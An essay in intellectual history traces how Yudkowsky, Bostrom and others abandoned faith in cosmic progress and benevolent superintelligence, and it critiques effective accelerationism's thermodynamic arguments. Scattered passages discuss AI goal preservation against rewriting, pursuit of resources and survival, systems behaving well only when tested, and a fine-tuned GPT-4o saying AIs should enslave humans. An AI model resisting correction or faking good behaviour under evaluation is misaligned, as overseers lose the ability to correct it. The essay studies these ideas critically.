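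Bostrom made the stronger argument about motivation. Yudkowsky did not explain why intelligence should make wickedness impossible, and most of his reply is about how hard it would be to choose the right goals. But Yudkowsky was right about that difficulty, and Bostrom was too confident about the safeguards. A rule that lets humans overrule the machine works only if the machine understands "human" and "democratic" as intended and wants to obey the rule.

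Yudkowsky's own proposal faced a similar difficulty. In September 1998 he proposed a "Prime Directive" against putting arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into an AI. The Australian writer Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal can know in advance what another intelligence will regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky conceded that the directive might not be achievable and suggested a looser version, in which programmers would check the reasoning behind any goals, make sure the AI knew it was fallible, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". But the programmers would still have to decide how the AI should weigh reasons, and a mistake there could grow just as a mistaken goal could.

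By March 1999 Yudkowsky had separated his design from objective morality. The AI only had to assume that one of its options was "most correct", which readers were free to take as most correct "to the AI". This made the design easier to defend but weakened the moral argument, because the AI could judge an option correct that everyone else would judge terrible. The day after explaining this change, he called the question of how superintelligences would treat humans a "fifty-fifty coinflip".

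### What Extropians found in Tipler

Anders Sandberg is the clearest case of someone on the list borrowing from Tipler. In July 2000 he wrote that he liked Tipler's calculations and that they "were what made me become a transhumanist". But he thought Tipler had made a big mistake, both as science and as religion, in treating the Omega Point as necessary rather than just possible. Sandberg also doubted Tipler's argument that the final minds would be kind.

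Sandberg thought the Omega Point might instead become a goal for engineers. He called this the transhumanist perspective in *Tipler page*, his critical essay on Tipler's theory. In March 1999 he told the list that if physics allowed an Omega Point, he would put whatever resources he had into building one. He worried that people who expected someone in the future to raise the dead would become passive, and might even neglect things that could save lives now.

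Sandberg thanks the members of an Omega Point Theory Mailing List for discussions that inspired large parts of his essay. Not all of the members agreed. He quotes Mitch Porter's reply to Cosma Shalizi, who had objected that a universe that lasts for ever has "infinite time for error, coincidence and malice". Porter answered that it also has infinite time for forethought and for avoiding errors. The two possibilities do not quite balance, because extinction needs to happen only once. But if life could halve the risk in each successive age, starting from 1 percent, the total risk would stay below 2 percent for ever. Porter's optimism therefore requires forethought to improve quickly and without limit.

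Others on the list were interested in Tipler as a physicist. Clark (1998), in *The Physics of Immortality*, reposted a review he had first sent to the list in 1996. He had put off reading Tipler's book because he expected it to be bad, but found it quite good. He wished Tipler had spent less time justifying existing religious beliefs, but thought critics were unfair to call the theory pseudoscience, because it made predictions that could be proved wrong. Consistent with this, he later called the accelerating expansion of the universe very bad news for the theory.

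In the summer of 2000, the list discussed an Italian writer named Formenti, who had called extropianism a "cyber-anarchic-religious movement" with an "omega-point-deity". One member guessed that the deity was the superintelligence that would emerge from AI. LaTorra replied by summarizing Tipler's theory and recommending his book. That a member had to guess suggests that not all Extropians shared the Omega Point as a creed.

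### Did transhumanists inherit Teilhard's framework?

Steinhart claims that Teilhard influenced transhumanism more widely than these threads suggest. He traces a line from Teilhard through Barrow and Tipler to Moravec and Kurzweil, and says that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. He complains that Bostrom's detailed history of the movement mentions Teilhard only once, in passing.

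Bostrom mentions Teilhard only once, when he distinguishes two versions of the singularity idea. He traces the main version through the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good to Vinge, and a separate, "eschatological" version, concerned with the end of the world, from Teilhard to Tipler. He says the eschatological ideas "have not caught on" among transhumanists or scientists. That is broadly right about the theory as a whole, but it leaves out people like Sandberg, who became a transhumanist because of Tipler's calculations.

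Bostrom and Steinhart each had reasons for treating Teilhard as they did. Bostrom writes that he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association partly to make transhumanism academically respectable and free of "cultishness", which made it inconvenient to claim a Jesuit mystic as a forerunner. Steinhart wanted transhumanists to study Teilhard because it might help them find allies among liberal Christians and defend themselves against conservative ones.

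Parts of Steinhart's lineage are well documented, such as Tipler's borrowing of the name "Omega Point" and Julian Huxley's enthusiasm for Teilhard's book. Bostrom quotes Huxley's proposal of the word "transhumanism" without mentioning his connection to Teilhard, and credits Max More with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The link from Tipler to Moravec is also not simple. Sandberg points out that Moravec had already suggested in *Mind Children* that a superintelligence could resurrect the dead. That book appeared in 1988, six years before Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality*.

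The claim about unknowing influence is harder to test. People can absorb an idea without learning its source, but a resemblance to Teilhard is evidence of his influence only if the idea is distinctively his. The idea that the universe rises from simple matter to complex societies is not distinctively his, since Spencer published it 24 years before Teilhard was born. Teilhard's distinctive idea was that people would unite through love around a divine centre that already exists, and nothing like it appears in Yudkowsky's posts or Bostrom's replies.

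The Extropians valued self-transformation and individual liberty, and were wary of merging minds. Bostrom's first reply to Yudkowsky was in a thread titled "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?". The Borg are villains in *Star Trek* who absorb other species into a collective mind. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought that enhanced minds might eventually merge into one, but neither presented this as the purpose of evolution. Steinhart is therefore right that Omega Point ideas reached some transhumanists through Tipler, but he has not shown that many of them were unknowingly following Teilhard.

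### Moral truth, not cosmic direction

Yudkowsky named his sources fairly often, and Teilhard and Tipler were not among them. He credited Vinge and Regis, and *The Singularitarian Principles* traces the movement to transhumanism, Extropianism and libertarian science fiction. *Singularity Analysis* takes many of its scenarios from novels by Vinge, David Brin, Greg Egan and others. Tipler's ideas may have reached Yudkowsky indirectly, since he read the same mailing list as Sandberg and Clark, but his argument did not depend on them.

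Yudkowsky came closest to cosmic teleology in 1999. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, he wrote that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors", and that every other technological species has the same role (Yudkowsky, 1999). In *The Singularitarian Principles* he called the creation of greater intelligence a natural stage in the life of any intelligent species, one that even evolution would reach within a million years. This is a form of the direction claim, but he noticed evidence that did not fit. If intelligent species regularly produce superintelligences, we might expect to see signs of them in the sky, and we do not. He admitted that he could think of no outcome for intelligent life that explained this.

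*The Singularitarian Principles* also rejects the idea that the universe guarantees a singularity. Yudkowsky described the singularity as a natural event that people have to bring about with technology, and distinguished it from destiny, which happens whatever we do. Someone who believed the singularity was humanity's inevitable destiny for moral reasons could still be a singularitarian, but he asked such people to keep quiet about that belief. An earlier definition of "singularitarian" had included anyone who promoted the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, but he restricted the word to people who work to make one happen.

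Yudkowsky also did not think that evolution or cooperation would make superintelligences good. In *Singularity Analysis* he listed evolution and game theory among the foundations of human life that superintelligence would definitely sweep away. He thought superintelligences might not compete at all, and that if they did, the result would look nothing like human society. Tipler's argument for kindness, by contrast, relied on repeated dealings among the final minds. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, proposed something similar for machines. He wanted to give an AI a rule to pursue its own long-term interest, and expected it to discover that the choices best for itself were also the least harmful to others. Yudkowsky called this "exactly wrong", because it would impose Lorrey's moral prejudices on the machine.

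His confidence that superintelligences would be ethical therefore rested on moral truth. If reasoning alone could lead a mind to the good and make it act accordingly, it would do so even in a universe with no overall direction. Evidence from the fossil record or about the fate of the universe could neither support nor refute this idea, but a single mind that understood morality perfectly and did not care about it would refute it.

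## Yudkowsky and Bostrom's case against relying on cosmic progress

About four years after his 1998 exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence might have no interest in morality. He had previously expected any such mind to be good, but now expected it to destroy humanity unless its builders worked out how to prevent that. Bostrom had never believed that intelligence brings goodness. In 2004 he went further, arguing that evolution could go on producing more complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating everything that makes life worth living.

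### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky told the story in blog posts in September and October 2008. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traces his change of mind to a small worry he had in 2000. He thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to object. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life had no meaning. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, whose money had started Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored this preference.

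Yudkowsky therefore began to design a fallback morality, which programmers could give to a machine in case it found no morality of its own. He now thinks the work mattered much more than his reason for doing it, because it made him ask for the first time how a machine would represent a moral goal, instead of leaving that to a mysterious essence of rightness.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document from June 2001, treated benevolence as something engineers have to design. Yudkowsky answered the objection that morality is relative by pointing out that nearly everyone, from their own point of view, would dislike an AI that wiped out the human species. Programmers therefore had at least one definite goal, whether or not they could achieve it.

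He also wanted the AI to allow for mistakes in its instructions by treating the programmers' description of friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the AI should give the plan an 81 percent chance of being friendly. Its doubt about the description is a reason to keep asking the programmers, but only if its goal is already to be friendly, whatever friendliness turns out to be. Someone has to build in that goal, which is close to the advice from Bostrom that Yudkowsky had rejected in 1998.

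Yudkowsky had not yet given up his old view. *Creating Friendly AI* still mentions the discovery of objective morality as something that might break an AI loose from its programmers. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that in 2001 he regarded Friendly AI as insurance against "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This insurance made it easier for him to admit first a 10 percent and then a 20 percent chance that he had been wrong. It also let him keep his plans almost unchanged, and he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

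Yudkowsky dates the final break to late 2002. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, it came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about an unthinking physical effect that restricted which futures could happen. He had already compared human intelligence with natural selection, and this third example helped him see what they had in common. He called it an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. An intelligent machine does this with a model that predicts the results of its actions and a utility function that ranks those results. With a different ranking, the same machine would steer toward something else. Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

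These dates come from memory. Yudkowsky says he is unsure of the order of events, and a reader who had followed his work remembered the change happening about a year earlier. He had changed his mind by December 2004 at the latest, when he told the SL4 mailing list, a successor to the Extropian discussions, that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", or superintelligences. He partly blamed the adults who kept telling him when he was a child that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought they were wrong about humans, but that arguing against them had led him to a mistaken belief about machines.

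By then he had also proposed a new source for the machine's goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Giving him box A would not help him. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligence should likewise work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It should act where these wishes agree, and require more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. If the wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the project should fail visibly and safely.

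The machine would still do much of the moral thinking, as in 1997, but it would start from what is in human brains instead of from pure logic. Yudkowsky also warned that choosing a good goal was not the hardest part. An AI that learned to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because nothing in its training had distinguished a smile from a picture of one.

### Why better reasoning does not change a mind's goals

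The argument behind this change is short. A mind that considers adopting new goals has to judge them by some standard, and the only standards it has are the ones it already holds. Suppose a machine can plan the future in two ways and predicts the results correctly:

| Plan | Paperclips made | People living well |
|---|---|---|
| Use all resources for paperclips | 1,000 | 0 |
| Use most resources for people | 10 | 1,000 |

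A machine that values only paperclips will choose the first plan, and one that values people will choose the second. They agree about every number in the table, and neither has made a mistake. More intelligence would make their predictions more accurate and might reveal better plans, but it would not make either machine care about the other column. The paperclip machine would also refuse to have its goals rewritten, since it could foresee that this would lead to fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky later made the same point about Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill them.

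In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected a mind to lose any goal it could not justify. He later thought that a mind could protect a goal without justifying it to itself. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he says his mistake was to assume that what is right is the same as what would persuade every possible mind. "No Universally Compelling Arguments", a post from June 2008, explains that no argument could persuade every possible mind, because minds are physical systems, and if one system hears an argument and agrees, it is possible to build another that hears the same argument and does something else. Moral questions may still have true answers, but a machine could know these answers as a historian knows the rules of an extinct religion, without any inclination to follow them.

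A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* called Roko objected that human minds have no single ranking of possible futures, and that he had seen no evidence that minds acquire one when they modify themselves. The objection is reasonable because people do change what they care about after an argument or an experience. But they usually do so by appealing to something else they value, such as fairness or consistency. A machine with a similar mixture of unsettled values might change in similar ways, but a different mixture could lead to different changes. If Roko is right, the future goals of such machines are harder to predict, but this doesn't show that they would converge on good ones.

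### Evolution without foresight or kindness

Yudkowsky also attacked the idea that evolution can be trusted as a guide. In "An Alien God" (2007), he pointed out that foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes, so a single designer of both would be working against itself. Evolution can produce both because no designer chooses the overall result. A gene becomes more common only if the animals that carry it leave more descendants. Being useful in a thousand generations does not help it spread now, and it can spread even if it causes terrible suffering. Yudkowsky compared evolution to Azathoth, the blind and mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

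T. H. Huxley had already said that the cosmic process is no moral guide, and Yudkowsky added an explanation of where human values come from. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asked why natural selection did not just make organisms want descendants. A creature with that one aim would eat fatty food only while this helped it reproduce, and it would not invent condoms or cookies. Humans instead have many separate desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, and they still pursue these when doing so no longer helps them reproduce. A process can therefore select for one thing for millions of years and produce minds that want something else. This also means that human values depend on the particular history of one species, so a mind with a different history has no obvious reason to share them.

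Yudkowsky thought his own mistake went deeper than any of these arguments. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes a feeling that the future could not really go wrong. He had accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he thought that if humanity survived, the singularity would come and would be too intelligent for anything to corrupt. He realised only in late 2002 "that Nature was allowed to kill me".

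In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky describes a thought experiment he invented to break this habit. It uses the Game of Life, in which every square on a grid is either on or off and a simple rule about neighbouring squares determines what happens next. Since the game can in principle run any computation, it could contain thinking beings. If a kind God existed, God would step in whenever someone running the game on a real computer was about to cause something too horrible. But what follows from a given starting pattern and the rules is also a purely mathematical question, and God cannot change its answer any more than the answer to a sum. In this imaginary world, a conqueror like Genghis Khan might torture innocent people, enjoy it and die happy, because nothing in the rules protects the innocent. He then asks whether this world is starting to sound familiar.

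Yudkowsky wrote the essay partly for atheists who still feel that certain things are not allowed to happen. He says they place this trust in things like democracy, technology and "positive-sum games", the mutually beneficial dealings on which Robert Wright based his optimism. Wright allowed that humanity might blow up the world, so the criticism applies less to him than to some of his readers.

The thought experiment removes a reason for ignoring the danger of a disaster, though it does not show that one is likely. The rules of the Game of Life contain nothing about happiness either, so a world that runs on them could also turn out extremely well. Someone who expects progress to continue has to identify what is causing it and ask whether that cause will last.

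### Bostrom: a future with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gives a detailed account of how progress might continue and still end badly. It covers threats that could cause our extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In one sudden disaster, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In a slower one, a technologically advanced civilisation evolves until the things we value have all but disappeared.

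"The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) is about the slow danger. Bostrom begins with what he calls the Panglossian view, after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. On this view, evolution has led from simple cells to human culture, so we can expect it to lead to something better still. Bostrom answers that our past is a biased sample. Observers can exist only where evolution has produced them, so they would look back on a successful history even if such histories were rare. Even a real trend could stop when the conditions that produced it changed.

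Bostrom thought that if people could upload their minds, selection that used to take thousands of years could happen very quickly, because an upload could copy itself as easily as a computer copies a file. He described two ways such a world might lose what is valuable.

In the first scenario, uploads compete for work and find it cheaper to buy modules for abilities such as arithmetic or language than to develop those abilities themselves. Modules that follow a common standard are easier to combine, so minds are gradually taken apart and rebuilt from the most efficient pieces. In the end there may be only a network of specialised programs that trade services with one another. The network might be enormously productive and more complex than anything on Earth today, but no part of it would be organised in the way that consciousness requires, so nobody would benefit from its continued economic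 growth.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humans spend a lot of time on music, jokes, sport, friendship and love. Some biologists think these activities spread partly because they let people show off their health and intelligence, since it is hard to dance well without being healthy or to be witty without being intelligent. An upload might prove its abilities more easily by letting an inspector examine its code. The activities would then use resources without giving any competitive advantage, and minds that gave them up would have more resources for copying themselves.

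Even a small cost would be enough. Suppose that 99 percent of minds keep some leisure and increase by 8 percent in each cycle of copying, while 1 percent have none and increase by 10 percent:

| Cycles of copying | Minds with leisure | Minds that only work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 100 | 94% | 6% |
| 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% |

If a cycle takes one day, this happens in less than a year and a half. No mind has to be cruel or want this result, and almost all might dislike it.

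Even as their share falls, the minds with leisure can keep growing in number if there is plenty of room, and they can live well as a tiny minority if the law protects their property. But at these rates even the slower group would become about 50 quadrillion times larger in 500 cycles, so everyone would soon run short of energy and computers. The minds with leisure would then depend on property rights that the majority had little reason to respect.

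Bostrom's first scenario also depends on whether a system has to be conscious to be intelligent and flexible, which is an open question. If it does, competition will preserve consciousness as it preserves other useful abilities, but otherwise nothing prevents consciousness from being lost. Bostrom presented the two scenarios as possibilities and did not claim that either was likely. They still answer cosmic optimism directly, because intelligence and complexity keep increasing in both without making the outcome good.

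### Hanson's race between the stars

The economist Robin Hanson, another member of the Extropian list, had described a similar mechanism in "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998). He wanted to predict how a civilisation would spread through space without guessing what its members would want. He argued that their original wishes would hardly matter, because the fastest colonists would always reach new stars first, and their descendants would set out from there.

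Suppose, for example, that neighbouring stars are ten light-years apart and ships fly at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One group spends 980 years at every star, building cities and enjoying life, before it sends out more ships. A second group spends 80 years turning everything it finds into ships and then leaves. The first group advances one star every 1,000 years, while the second advances one every 100. After 10,000 years, the first group has travelled 100 light-years and the second has travelled 1,000. If the stars are evenly spread, the second group has reached a thousand times as many of them, even if nearly everyone at the start belonged to the first group.

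Hanson's title compares the colonists to herders who ruin a common pasture because anything they leave will go to someone else. Colonists who stopped to conserve a star's resources would fall behind, so those at the frontier would be the ones who used them up. In this model life fills the universe, as Kurzweil hoped, but the colonists use nearly everything to reach the next star. Since no message travels faster than light, a disapproving government on Earth could not catch up with them to stop them.

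### Taking control of evolution

Bostrom concluded that if competition favoured worthless forms of life, people could prevent the outcome only by controlling evolution. They could do this by changing what evolution rewards, for instance by taxing minds that only work and subsidising those that live the kind of life we value. They would not need to decide who could have children or copies. In the example above, a tax that cut the first group's growth from 10 to 8 percent would keep its share at 1 percent for ever.

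Such a tax works only if nobody can escape it. If a single country refused to collect it, the minds that only work would multiply there and eventually outnumber everyone else. Bostrom therefore thought the policy would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It would also have to exist before anyone left for the stars, because by Hanson's reasoning it could never catch those who had already gone.

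The remedy, a singleton, has serious dangers of its own. If it adopted a bad policy, it would have no rivals to show that there was a better one, and a cruel singleton might last as long as the universe. Bostrom therefore argues for accepting this risk only if uncontrolled competition would be worse, and nobody knows how likely that is.

The people who build AI compete too. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to win. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. If both were right, the careful team would need some way to slow the others down. Vinge had described the same problem in 1993 without proposing a solution.

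### Possible minds and likely minds

Yudkowsky and Bostrom later gave these ideas their best-known forms. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future would be almost worthless if it left out even one important part of human values. His most famous example is boredom. A mind with all our other values but no aversion to repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. This example is less decisive than he thought. Leslie, in his review of Tipler, saw no harm in repetition that nobody notices, and someone who agrees will not find this future worthless. But the example does show how a small omission from our values can change the whole future if a powerful mind acts on the rest.

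In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He defined intelligence as the ability to find effective means to an end. He allowed that moral facts might exist and that a fully rational being might have to follow them, but a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being fully rational in that sense. The thesis made explicit what he had told Yudkowsky in 1998. He added that minds with very different goals would often seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, so a superintelligence could be dangerous to humans without being hostile to them.

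The same year, Muehlhauser and Helm, two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, tried to explain in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) why the opposite view comes naturally. They cited research showing that people associate intelligence with other good qualities, such as self-confidence and carefulness, partly because they admire intelligence. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, and mentioned as evidence that criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that this pattern may depend on human brains and human societies, so it is weak evidence about machines.

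They also tested several moral theories on an imaginary genie that follows its instructions literally. If it has to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant moment. If it has to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If it has to satisfy people's desires, it may find it easiest to rewire them so that they want only to lie on the ground. These cases show how hard it is to write down what we value, but they are less convincing as forecasts because they assume that programmers will have to do so.

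These arguments all establish that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, but it could still be very unlikely. Yudkowsky often relied on what he called "the smallness of the target in the search space". Very few of the goals a mind could have would be good for humans, so a mind whose goals came about by accident would almost certainly be bad for us. Yet nearly every possible string of letters is gibberish, and books still contain mostly sentences because writers do not choose letters at random. Developers do not choose goals at random either, since they train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the behaviour they want.

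Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answered in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training does not reliably produce the goals that developers reward. Their main comparison is again with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners. In a review that September, the philosopher William MacAskill replied that developers have advantages evolution lacked. They can watch a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up, and can correct it much more precisely. This weakens the comparison considerably, though less so for a system intelligent enough to recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

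Experiments on language models also suggest that their values are far from random. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The larger models chose more consistently, and their preferences were more alike. Optimists expect this kind of convergence, but the models did not converge on good values in every respect. GPT-4o, for instance, valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American ones. The models had also learned from similar text, which may explain their similar preferences better than their intelligence does.

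Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that the model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. Apparently it had learned from human writing which kinds of behaviour go together, so training it in one kind of bad conduct brought out others. A mind with such knowledge is much easier to make good than a mind drawn at random. But GPT-4o's knowledge of goodness did not keep it good, since a modest amount of the wrong training was enough to make it behave badly.

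The optimists' strongest reply therefore concerns how people make AI rather than the universe. If an AI's goals depend on its training, then good training is a reason for hope, and evolution or the growth of intelligence gives no further reason. Bostrom could accept this and keep the orthogonality thesis, because in 2012 he also said that people might predict a machine's goals from how its designers made it.

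### Deep atheism

In "Deep Atheism and AI Risk" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the attitude that replaced cosmic trust "deep atheism". He describes it as a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence, and takes Yudkowsky as his main example. Unlike many people who do not believe in God, deep atheists do not trust something else, such as evolution, history or reason, to do part of God's work. They regard nature as indifferent, and because they accept the orthogonality thesis, they think a powerful mind might be just as indifferent. They therefore expect to have to make a good future themselves.

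Carlsmith has a lot of sympathy for this attitude but thinks it needs as much scrutiny as the trust it replaced. In a later essay, "An Even Deeper Atheism", he asks why the mistrust should stop at machines. If a small difference in values can ruin the future when a superintelligence acts on it, the differences between humans may be enough to ruin it too. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* relies on people's wishes growing more alike as they learn and reflect. Yudkowsky no longer believed that all minds would converge on the same goals, but he still hoped that human minds would to some extent. This hope is much more modest, because humans share a history and similar brains, but it also needs evidence.

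Mistrust can also be mistaken, but it is a sensible starting point for someone about to do something irreversible, because a builder who wrongly trusts a machine may not get a second chance. Starting from mistrust does not establish that the world is hostile. People learn whom to trust by watching how others behave, and nothing in Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's arguments rules out learning whether to trust a machine in the same way, provided there is time to watch it.

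### Other reasons why the optimism faded

Omega Point ideas might have lost their appeal even without being refuted. In 1998, just before Yudkowsky changed his mind, the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating made Tipler's theory much harder to believe. The discovery probably explains why later researchers showed so little interest in Tipler, but it does not explain Yudkowsky's reversal, since his confidence had never rested on cosmology.

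Religious associations may also have put people off. In January 2006, Broderick (2006) posted *Tipler's extreme silliness* to the SL4 list, quoting Tipler's attempt to explain the virgin birth. Tipler proposed that Jesus was a man with two X chromosomes, one of which had genes for maleness inserted into it. He put the chance of such a birth at one in 120 billion even if only two genes were involved, which would make it unique in human history. He added that if the universe could not reach the Omega Point without this birth, the probability of the birth became one. Anyone who assumes that the universe will reach the Omega Point can use the same reasoning to declare any event certain, by claiming that the Omega Point requires it.

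Embarrassment about religion cannot explain when Yudkowsky changed his mind, however. Members of the Extropian list were already arguing in a thread called "Singularity-worship" in December 1996, when he was at his most confident. Comparisons to religion also continued after he gave up that confidence. He was warning of disaster by 2008, but Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, which refers to an interview with him that year, still lists him with a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of intelligent people with preposterous beliefs.

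A wish for academic respectability explains how people wrote more than what they believed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and a research centre could more easily win support for studying existential risk than the final destiny of mind. But he had rejected the link between intelligence and goodness in 1998, before he had an institute to protect. Yudkowsky had no academic career, and he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that his new position lowered his standing among others who hoped to build a general AI. They respected people who were ready to write code, and he now had to tell them that he did not know how to build one safely.

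## Effective accelerationism: trusting the thermodynamics of growth

In 2022 effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", took up the trust in cosmic progress that Yudkowsky had abandoned. The movement holds that the physics of energy favours ever more intelligence and that people should therefore develop AI as fast as they can. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to a tweet that May from an anonymous user called Beff Jezos. In 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding a chip company, Extropic.

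The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear AI. "We decided to troll them a bit," Verdon says in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion. But the theory behind the joke was serious. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his boast that his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

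### From heat to markets

Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in sunlight or petrol. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the claim that matter rearranges itself to capture free energy and turn it into waste heat. They say the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this. They treat evolution as a special case, since organisms that copy themselves capture more energy than those that don't, and intelligence helps them find new supplies.

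Effective accelerationists apply the same reasoning to companies and states, which compete for resources. Because markets direct capital to the competitors that use it best, they regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, a view they share with the British philosopher Nick Land. They see AI as a continuation of this process and want to speed it up, which they call following the "will of the universe". An early manifesto, which Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*, says that the engine of technology and capitalism "cannot be stopped".

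Jezos and bayeslord oppose regulation partly because of a theorem by the British statistician Ronald Fisher. Selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. If three equally common types leave an average of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 offspring per member, average fitness rises by 0.7 percent in the next generation. If they leave 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it rises by 17 percent. Jezos and bayeslord infer that a society adapts fastest when people are free to try very different things.

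But fitness here means only number of offspring, and a tumour with more varied cells also evolves drug resistance faster. The theorem also assumes that something survives each round. A country can let a hundred start-ups gamble because everyone else survives if ninety-nine fail, but some gambles with AI would affect all of humanity. If each new generation of AI carried a 1 percent chance of killing everybody, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations.

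Steve Hsu, a physicist who interviewed Verdon in 2026, suggested that people who fear AI would welcome variety as long as they could keep the risk of the worst outcomes low. Verdon replied that this trade is impossible because breakthroughs also come from the extremes. Drug regulation suggests that the trade is possible, since it slows innovation without ending it. Regulators let companies invent thousands of new molecules but require them to test each drug on a few people before selling it to millions.

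### What England's physics shows

Jezos and bayeslord took their physics from Jeremy England, who developed it at MIT. England built on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Under this relation, a process that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely to happen as to run exactly backwards. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling. A process that releases 10 kT of heat is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to happen as to reverse.

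England asked what this means for matter that keeps receiving energy from outside, as matter on Earth does from the Sun. When a clump of molecules is shaken at a steady rhythm, most arrangements hardly respond, but a few resonate and absorb enough energy to cross a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then lose that energy as heat, they cannot easily go back. Over time, the clump may settle into arrangements that absorbed and released a lot of energy as they formed. England called this dissipative adaptation. It could help explain how matter began to look suited to its surroundings before anything could reproduce.

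The e/acc version omits an important condition. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, checks one of England's derivations and finds no mistakes, but points out that dissipation is only one of several influences. An arrangement's likelihood also depends on how close it is to thermal equilibrium and how easily matter can reach that arrangement. Suppose arrangement A releases 5 kT more heat than arrangement B, which by itself makes A about 150 times more likely. If A is also a million times harder to reach, B is the more likely result by nearly 7,000 to 1.

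The post compares a tree with bare soil. Sunlight that falls on either ends up as heat, so the tree adds little to the total dissipation. Mercury has no life, but it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth because it is much closer to the Sun, though smaller. Forests absorb more sunlight than pale sand, but fresh asphalt absorbs more than a forest, so judging by dissipation alone would favour a car park over a forest. England's mathematics also does not apply to the universe, because it describes systems with an outside source of energy, and nobody knows of one for the universe.

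A reader's comment below *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England warned that his idea "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", because reality was more complicated than his account. In 2021 he and several colleagues reported an experiment in which small flapping robots, confined in a ring, settled into the patterns in which they jostled one another least randomly. Order can therefore emerge without a general drive to dissipate more. Even *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, which endorses aligning with the will of the universe, predicts that explaining life and consciousness will require new physics.

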